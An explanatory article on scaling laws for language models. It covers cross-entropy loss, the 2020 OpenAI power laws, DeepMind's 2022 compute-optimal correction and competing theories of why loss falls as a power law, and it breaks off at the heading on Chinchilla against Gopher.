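# Scaling laws for language models and the debate over whether scaling alone will bring further gains

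## What a scaling law measures

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the amount of computing used in training. Researchers get the formula by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. OpenAI published the best-known early set in 2020, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The laws matter to companies that build language models because a laboratory can train a series of small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a far more expensive model will predict text. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman called prediction this precise unusual in the history of software and said it lets research teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that they will pay off.

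People disagree about whether scaling alone will keep producing better systems, partly because the quantity that a scaling law predicts is much narrower than intelligence or usefulness.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. The text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and other words the rest. To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end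 and repeats.

Predicting the next word well takes knowledge, even though the task looks trivial. A model that puts a high probability on "2" after "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that can complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf. Both examples come from Jurafsky and Martin.

Researchers score a model on held-out text, meaning text kept out of its training, by looking at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "She waited at the bus stop". After "She waited at", the model gives 0.5 to "the", then 0.25 to "bus", then 0.8 to "stop". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, measured in nats per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of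 1 would have a loss of zero. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given "bus" a probability of only 0.01, that token would have contributed 4.6 instead of 1.39 to the sum being averaged.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and here it is about 2.15. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, some authors call it "log-perplexity".

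Loss figures from different sources are hard to compare. A model has a lower loss on repetitive computer code than on poetry, and cutting the same text into shorter tokens changes the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues say the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. Only the rate at which loss falls might carry over from one setting to another.

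### Size, data and compute

The other side of the formula has three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and is the usual measure of the model's size. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

For a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, compute (C), parameters (N) and training tokens (D) are related by C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues derive the six by counting the operations needed per token. In the forward pass, which processes a token and produces a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many,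 or 4N. Together they take 6N operations per token, which gives 6ND over D tokens. The estimate leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the ones before it, which is small as long as the model is wide compared with the length of text it processes at once.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years for that, which is why such runs use thousands of processors in parallel. The formula is only approximate. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens, it gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, while the paper reports 5.76 × 10²³.

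Because C depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, the same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had used for Gopher. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C.

### Power laws

The simplest scaling law has the form L = (x₀/x)^α, where L is the loss, x is N, D or C, and x₀ and α are constants that come out of the fit. This is a power law. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

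log L = α log x₀ − α log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So on log-log axes, where each step along the axis multiplies the quantity by ten instead of adding to it, the points line up.

The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as x grows. Multiplying x by k multiplies the loss by k^(−α), wherever on the line one starts. Going from a million dollars of compute to ten million therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from ten million to a hundred million. Optimists and pessimists can cite the same line, since the percentage cut stays constant but each one takes ten times as much spending as the last.

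Researchers called such lines learning curves well before deep learning. Theoretical work by Shun-ichi Amari and others in the early 1990s predicted that error should fall as a power of the number of training examples, with exponents such as −0.5 or −1. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using increasingly large parts of a billion-word corpus. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) review this history in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* and report much more extensive measurements. At the Chinese company Baidu, they divided training sets for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition into pieces, each roughly double the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each piece. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

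Power laws appeared in all four fields, but their exponents were between about −0.07 and −0.35, far shallower than theory had led people to expect. Language was among the slowest to improve. Word-level models had an exponent of −0.066, and two quite different network designs gave almost the same value. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of −0.5, but would take nearly 39,000 times as much with −0.066, if the power law held that far.

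Both sides of the later debate can find support in this paper. Better architectures moved the line down without making it steeper, which supports spending on scale. But Hestness and colleagues also observed that language modeling would benefit immensely from a way to change the exponent, though they had not found one. A steeper line would mean better sample efficiency, so models would need less data to reach a given level of skill. The gap between the exponents −0.066 and −0.5 is a fair measure of how much room for improvement they thought there might be.

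### The floor under the curve

A pure power law approaches zero, but the loss on real text cannot, because text is partly unpredictable. If a passage reports a fair coin toss, the best possible model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "heads" and 0.5 to "tails", for an average loss of 0.69. A worse model that assigns 0.9 to "heads" and 0.1 to "tails" has an average loss of 1.20. Of that, 0.69 is irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove, and the remaining 0.51 is reducible.

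In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) write the law as L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α. The constant L∞ estimates the entropy of the data, its built-in unpredictability. The power-law term estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Hoffmann and colleagues use separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the floor. Adding parameters shrinks the second term and adding tokens shrinks the third, but neither changes E.

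The constant bends the line. In this invented example the reducible part starts at 2 and halves with every tenfold increase (an exponent of about 0.3), above a floor of 1:

| Scale | Reducible part | Total loss | Total, relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 90% |

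On log-log axes, the curve for total loss flattens as it nears the floor of 1. Subtracting the floor restores the straight line, so the total can flatten even while the reducible part of the loss keeps falling steadily.

Henighan and colleagues could locate the floor, the lowest achievable loss, for images of 8 by 8 pixels, and models with a billion parameters came close to it. They could not locate it for language, even with data from the largest models of the day. The floor also depends on the setup. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines it as an entropy that depends only on the data, and more preceding text can lower but never raise the uncertainty about the next token. In November 2026, OpenAI still counted the floor among the unknowns, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

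Fitting a scaling law depends a good deal on the judgment of whoever does it. Over a short range, a straight line and a gently bending curve can both fit the same points yet give different predictions at a thousand times the scale. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, point out that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law and so the conclusion. Despite their name, scaling laws are regularities in a particular kind of experiment, and no theory guarantees that they continue.

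### What happens after pretraining

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. A finished product has also had further training. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which the model continues training on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

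Using the model also takes compute, called inference compute. Producing a token needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a chain of reasoning 1,000 tokens long, and ten times that for 10,000 tokens. A developer can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or by having it produce many independent answers to the same problem, which is the simplest method that the lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe.

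OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats the training stages after pretraining as ways of drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Others give reinforcement learning (RL) a larger role. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 that RL can raise a model's abilities considerably without changing its pretraining loss. His example, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports in Chinese, was that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, yet o1 scores far higher on a combined index of benchmarks.

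"Scaling alone" can mean two things. In the strict sense, it means using the same pretraining recipe with more parameters, text and compute. In the broad sense, it means using more compute for any known recipe, including RL and long reasoning. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 is not evidence for scaling in the strict sense, but further gains from giving a known RL method more compute would be evidence for scaling in the broad sense. Scaling may therefore have stopped bringing gains in the strict sense while still bringing them in the broad sense. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl made a similar distinction between "model scaling" and "inference scaling" in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) recommended.

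The best-known argument for scale, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), concerns scaling in the broad sense. *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and similar shifts took place in speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge helps at first, but then progress stalls. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. His evidence is historical, with no fitted curve, and it gives no reason to think that any one learning recipe, including next-token prediction, is the last one needed.

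### Three claims in one

People who say that scaling works may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that loss will keep falling as models grow, that lower loss will bring new abilities, or that scaling will lead to systems that learn as well as humans do.

A scaling law directly predicts only loss. Anyone with the budget can test the prediction by training a larger model and comparing its held-out loss with the predicted value. The prediction can fail if suitable text runs out, if loss flattens toward its minimum sooner than the fit implied, or if large training runs become too hard to carry out well.

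The formula does not connect loss to abilities. The loss is an average over every token, most of which have nothing to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a calculation right, and a model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The model has become competent at calculation, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.0045, which would barely show on a graph. Pachocki considers loss the best single measure of progress but concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Henighan and colleagues found a related effect in images. After further training to classify pictures, larger models kept getting steadily better at classification, even where the loss on generating pictures had nearly leveled off. Small reductions in loss can therefore be useful even near its lower limit.

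Human-level learning is the most ambitious of the three claims and the furthest from anything the laws measure. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need more than 4,800 years to read what GPT-3 read in training, yet people learn to talk, reason and pick up a trade on a tiny fraction of that. Scale helps somewhat, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer training examples. Henighan and colleagues tested whether larger models also cope better with unfamiliar problems, using computer-generated mathematics problems harder than any in the training set. Larger models did better on these, but only to the extent that they also did better on familiar problems. The models were small by present standards and trained on artificial exercises, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of current systems. Sutton calls for agents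 "that can discover like we can", and a falling loss on text that people have already written is at best indirect evidence of that ability.

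## The 2020 laws: loss as a power of size, data and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported how a transformer's loss depends on its size and shape, the amount of training text and the length of training. Their laws cover only pretraining, which is scaling in the strict sense.

### What OpenAI trained

The team collected text from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, taking the upvotes as a sign that people found the pages worth reading. They set aside 660 million tokens as a test set and also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, so a model trained on the whole collection went through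 it about six times.

The parameter count N leaves out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a very small model the table can be far bigger than the rest of the network, and the trend in loss was much cleaner without it.

With N held fixed, loss changed by only a few percent across a wide range of network shapes. The team traded depth against width and varied the number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The schedule for adjusting the size of the updates during training also seemed mostly irrelevant, though DeepMind's 2022 correction reopened that question.

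The shape of a transformer made little difference within reasonable limits, but the type of network did matter. The team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use.

As the models grew, their loss on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as books or Wikipedia, fell along with their loss on the test set, and the gap between the two stayed roughly constant.

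### Three laws and a joint formula

Each of the three basic laws applies when only one quantity limits the model's performance. The last two columns of the table below follow from the exponents.

| Limiting quantity | Fitted law | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5.1% lower loss | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6.4% lower loss | about 1,500 times |
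| Compute, used optimally | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3.4% lower loss | about 1,000,000 times |

In the last law, C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. "Used optimally" means the developer picks the best model size for the available compute and trains the model in batches small enough to waste no compute. The team had trained every model at one batch size, so it calculated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches. Without that adjustment, the exponent was 0.057.

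The million in the bottom row is the factor by which compute must grow to halve the loss, 2 to the power 1/0.05, or 2²⁰. Because loss is a logarithm, halving it is a very large change, so the figure is a weaker argument against scaling than it looks. Going from a loss of 3.0 to 1.5 lowers perplexity from about 20 to 4.5. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, which lowers a loss of 3.0 to 2.67 and perplexity from 20 to 14.5. Whether that is worth ten times the money depends on what the model can do at a perplexity of 14.5 that it couldn't do at 20. The law sets no lower limit on loss, so it can't hold indefinitely as compute grows.

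The data law has less evidence behind it than the other two. Its trend spans a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with six for parameters and eight for compute. The smallest training set also fit the trend poorly. A model got through that set in 40 updates and began overfitting very early, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text.

When parameters and data both matter, Kaplan and colleagues combine them:

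L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The constants differ slightly from those in the table because this is a separate fit. The larger term inside the brackets mostly determines the loss. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 2.2 billion tokens of text, a tenth of the full collection, the formula gives a loss of 2.62. Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss only to 2.55. With unlimited text, the same increase in size would lower it from 2.32 to 1.95.

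According to the formula, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid overfitting, meaning that its loss stays within about 2% of what unlimited text would give. For a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly what the team had. Because the exponent is below one, data can grow more slowly than the model. A model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text.

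### Dividing a compute budget

Avoiding overfitting is a different matter from spending compute well. For a fixed budget, a developer has to decide how large a model to train and when to stop. Kaplan and colleagues answered this with a formula for the whole course of training when text is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if training went on forever. The second is the remaining loss that more training would remove, which shrinks quickly at first and then slowly.

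Compute is proportional to N times S times the batch size. If the batch size stays the same, doubling the model means halving the number of updates. A small model gets a long training run and finishes with almost nothing in the second term, but it is stuck with a high first term. A huge model has a low first term but gets so few updates that the second term is large. The best size lies in between, where making the model 1% larger lowers the first term by exactly as much as it raises the second. A 1% increase in N changes each term by a percentage proportional to its exponent, so the balance is

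0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term).

The second term is therefore about a tenth of the first. A developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach, and put the compute saved into a larger model. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of that level. By the paper's estimate, stopping at 10% instead of 2% reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

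Repeating the calculation for many budgets shows that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the number of tokens. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and be trained on 1.9 times as much text. The learning-curve formula implies an exponent of 0.71 for model size, close to the directly measured 0.73. But both figures come from the same runs, so an error in how the team trained its models would affect them equally.

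As compute grew, most of the extra text could go into larger batches, which many processors can handle at once, and the number of training steps grew only as C^0.03. A company with ten times as many chips could therefore train a better model in about the same number of steps. Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed no more than 20% extra compute to reach the same loss.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concludes that "big models may be more important than big data." DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that as compute increases, parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The general finding that loss falls predictably with compute still held.

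### Where the laws must collide

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws couldn't all hold indefinitely. If tokens grow only as C^0.27 and loss can fall no faster than D^-0.095, then loss can fall no faster than about C^-0.03. But the compute law has it falling as C^-0.05. On log-log axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could support.

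"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. These values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. The paper's cautious interpretation is that the laws break down at or before that point. More speculatively, it suggests that a model at that point may have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token roughly the entropy of language.

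The daring interpretation depends on data growing slowly, which was a feature of the recommended recipe, not of language. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, as the 2022 correction suggests, then under the data law loss can fall as C^-0.0475. This is nearly parallel to the compute law, so the two cross only at a much larger amount of compute.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues examined the same conflict using small images and suspected that optimization was the cause. A model doesn't learn everything it could from a single pass through the data, but larger models come closer. Part of the apparent gain from compute could come from this improvement, which must end once a model learns everything it can in one pass. They expected the compute curve to bend at that point and join the data curve, and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

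### Testing the trend with GPT-3

GPT-3 tested the laws with much more compute. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They cite the January paper as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. The largest run took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the predicted crossing. Even this model was too small by the January fit, which puts the optimal size for that much compute at roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one corrects for batch size.

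Brown and colleagues found that the loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This is the best single piece of evidence for the 2020 laws, because the trend held well beyond the data used to fit it. In their discussion of related work, though, they allow that one can perhaps detect a slight bend. A bend could mean that the loss was nearing its floor, or that the largest models needed more text, since they were trained on no more than the smallest.

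Outside researchers were already debating whether more scale would still help. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a program must use a whole passage to predict its last word. Doubling model size had raised the best score by only 1.5%, and they concluded that ever more hardware and data was the wrong direction. GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its prompt included a few solved examples. Its training data contained a sizable minority of the test passages, but a check by Brown and colleagues suggested that this had little effect on the score.

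GPT-3 surprised people most by its ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. It could do this with 10 to 100 examples, or sometimes with an instruction alone. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models benefited more from the examples. Progress was uneven, though, and GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that loss approximately followed a power law for models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but that Gopher, with 280 billion, deviated noticeably from it. Gopher's loss was close to the trend on a collection of old books and far from it on a set of news summaries. The paper leaves open whether Gopher had too little training or the power law itself was starting to fail. Too little training is the more likely explanation, because the 2022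 correction implies that Gopher was much too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on.

The basic pattern still appears in smaller experiments. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (February 2026) used ordinary next-token models as a baseline for another kind of language model. For the baseline models, the lowest loss and the best model size at each compute budget both followed approximate power laws, which supports the form of the law, at least over the range tested.

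### Other kinds of data

Henighan and colleagues tested whether the power law was peculiar to language by training the same type of network on images, video, pictures with captions and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The exponents for compute were 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.10 for images of 32 by 32, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics, compared with 0.048 for language in the GPT-3 runs. Language has the smallest exponent, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the other fits, unlike the language fit, subtract a constant from the loss.

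The best model size grew with compute in nearly the same way everywhere, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. The team found this the more surprising result. At the time, it seemed to strongly confirm the January advice to use extra compute mostly for larger models. Since 2022 it has looked more like a warning, because experiments that share a method can share a bias that comparing their results won't reveal.

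### From loss to intelligence

Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI were already looking beyond loss to abilities. They suggested that many abilities might lie along a spectrum that more scale would continuously unlock, so researchers would not need to find and fix each deficiency. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest early case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 in response to GPT-3. His strong version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on enough varied data, and increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

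The argument is that the small improvements late in a scaling curve are worth the most because of the order in which a model learns. Most of the early fall in loss comes from learning letter frequencies, spelling and common phrases, and grammar comes next. After that, the model can improve only by getting harder things right, such as which character in a story knows about the letter, or what the next line of a proof must be. Tokens that depend on these things are rare, so each gain barely lowers the average loss. But the loss can't keep approaching its floor without those gains, and on this view the most efficient way to predict what a reasoning person would write is, at some point, to reason.

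This claim is about scaling in the strict sense, and it goes well beyond what the 2020 papers measured. Its weak point is the assumption that once a model has learned the easy patterns, what remains to be learned is reasoning. Much of the remaining loss could come from obscure facts, names and turns of phrase, which a model can memorize one at a time. Loss could then fall as predicted over a wide range of model sizes while larger models mostly gained knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues saw both possibilities. They wrote that smooth changes in loss may hide qualitative changes, much as an economy's steady growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. They left it to later work to find out whether lower loss improves performance on tasks people care about.

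The hypothesis is also hard to test from a loss curve, because its supporters can credit the falling loss for any abilities that appear and explain missing ones by saying the loss has not fallen far enough. Settling the question requires measuring the abilities directly.

### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws and listed this first among their caveats. Without one, they wrote, it is difficult to know when to trust the laws. They compared their formulas to the gas laws, which chemists used before anyone could derive them from the motion of molecules. Several groups have since proposed underlying mechanisms to explain the scaling laws.

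Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan offered a geometric account in 2020. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible data, like a curved sheet in a much larger room. The sheet's dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. A network with N parameters can in effect cut the sheet into about N patches and fit a simple function to each. Doubling the number of patches would halve their width on a line, but in d dimensions it shrinks the width only by a factor of 2^(1/d), which is very little when d is large. The error inside a patch falls as about the fourth power of its width, so loss should fall as N grows, with an exponent of about 4/d.

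The theory is testable because it links two quantities that researchers can measure separately. An exponent of 0.076 would mean that text has a dimension of about 53. In the image results of Henighan and colleagues, the exponents for model size were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.13 for successively sharper images, implying dimensions of 17, 18 and 31. This is at least the direction the theory predicts, since a sharper image has more ways to vary. Extrapolating the power law, however, assumes that d stays the same as models pick up finer distinctions, and there is no independent reason to expect that of text.

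Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, fitted this idea into a wider scheme in 2021. When a developer holds the model fixed and keeps adding data, the remaining gap to the model's best possible loss comes from random variation in the sample. This variation averages out, so the gap shrinks as 1/D whatever the task. They call this variance-limited scaling. If the model is effectively unlimited and data are the bottleneck, or the other way round, the loss depends on how finely the network can resolve the sheet, and the exponent depends on the sheet's dimension. They call this resolution-limited scaling, and it accounts for the small exponents of language models. The joint formula from January 2020 already assumed the 1/D behavior, with admittedly thin theoretical support. The scheme implies that adding only data or only parameters soon leads to a plateau, but it doesn't predict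 how long the power law holds when both grow.

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues explained the same curves without using geometry. They suppose that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. If the k-th most often needed quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and models learn the most often needed quanta first, then a model that has learned n of them has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). A model learns each quantum abruptly, but thousands of these steps add up to a smooth power law. This would explain how abilities can emerge suddenly while the loss falls steadily.

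The theory also predicts that if a model needs to see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), slightly smaller than the exponent for parameters, α. Kaplan and colleagues instead found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076), though a fit that allowed for a minimum achievable loss could change both. Henighan and colleagues followed a thousand individual images and found that the loss on nearly every one fell smoothly as models grew, rather than in steps. A brief check of text passages showed the same. This doesn't refute the theory, because an image or a passage may draw on many skills at once, which would smooth out the steps. Extrapolating from the theory depends on rarer skills continuing in the same proportions, and nobody has a list of them.

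Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, object that most such theories apply to measures of error like the mean squared error and don't carry over directly to cross-entropy. They split the loss into three parts, based on the correct token's rank when all possible next tokens are ordered from most to least probable according to the model. Error-entropy measures how widely those ranks are spread over a body of text. Self-alignment measures the mismatch between how often the correct token has each rank and the probability the model typically gives it at that rank. Confidence reflects how large those probabilities are overall and is subtracted from the sum of the other two.

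Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, Yan and colleagues report that only error-entropy follows a robust power law. Error-entropy makes up most of the loss in small models and a shrinking share in large ones, so they expect total loss to depart from its power law as models grow. That would make extrapolations from the 2020 lines unreliable, but the evidence is modest. With all the models pooled, a power law explains 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia and 84% of the variation in ordinary loss, compared with 90% and 87% on web text. Within single families of models, ordinary loss sometimes fits better, and confidence sometimes follows a power law fairly well. Yan and colleagues also cite the January 2020 paper as evidence that the trend slows for very large models, but that paper reported no such deviation.

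*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, MIT, 2026) argues that a language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference adds a term to the loss that is inversely proportional to the network's width. Another term is inversely proportional to its depth, because the layers mostly reduce error by averaging. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so both terms would fall as N^(−1/3). This is much steeper than the 2020 exponent of 0.076, but it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while the 2020 exponent describes the total loss.

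Forecasting is harder because several quite different mechanisms all produce a power law. A straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence for any one of them. Depending on the mechanism, the trend could end because the dimension of the data changes, rare skills run short, or a growing share of the loss doesn't scale. A developer deciding whether to pay for a run ten times larger still has to rely mainly on how well earlier extrapolations turned out.

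## The 2022 correction: splitting a compute budget between model and data

The 2020 advice was to use most of any extra compute for a bigger model. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that this was wrong, and that GPT-3, Gopher and most other large models at the time were several times too big for the compute used to train them. They based this on more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Their correction concerns pretraining, which is scaling in the strict sense. It kept the idea of a scaling law but changed the recommended split. With ten times the compute, the new laws call for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, while the 2020 laws called for 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text.

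### Three ways to find the best split

For a fixed amount of compute, which model size gives the lowest loss? The DeepMind team answered this in three ways.

In the training-curve method, they trained models of various sizes, up to 10 billion parameters, four times each, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They plotted loss against compute and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The model size and number of training tokens in these best runs both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

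For the equal-compute method, the team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the larger models less text to keep compute fixed. The losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against model size, because models on the left are too small to make good use of their text and models on the right have seen too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. As the budget C increased, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the number of tokens as C^0.51.

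For the formula method, they fitted a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This implied exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. All three results are far from the 2020 values of 0.73 and 0.27. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide, because the formula method reuses the runs of the other two. But the team also repeated the equal-compute analysis on other data, and got model-size exponents of 0.50 for a different collection of web text and 0.53 for computer code.

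### Deriving the optimum

With a formula for the loss, anyone can calculate the best split. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss at a given budget depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As with the 2020 learning-curve formula, the best size is the one at which a slightly larger N would lower one term by exactly as much as it raised the other. Here that happens when

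αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The optimal split doesn't depend on the floor E, so finding it doesn't require knowing how predictable text is. The rates at which parameters and tokens grow with compute depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale.

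DeepMind's projections from the training-curve method give about 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, which is the source of the popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If a model with N parameters is trained on D = 20N tokens, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². For the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind had reported for Gopher, N is the square root of 4.8 × 10²¹, or about 69 billion parameters, and D is about 1.4 trillion tokens.

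The 2020 laws point to a very different model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, quote the 2020 rule as N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C/(8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.73. For the same budget, this rule gives a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on only 120 billion tokens, or one token for every seven parameters. Gopher lay between the two models.

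The new rule made getting enough text a much bigger concern. DeepMind estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what GPT-3 was trained on, and that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

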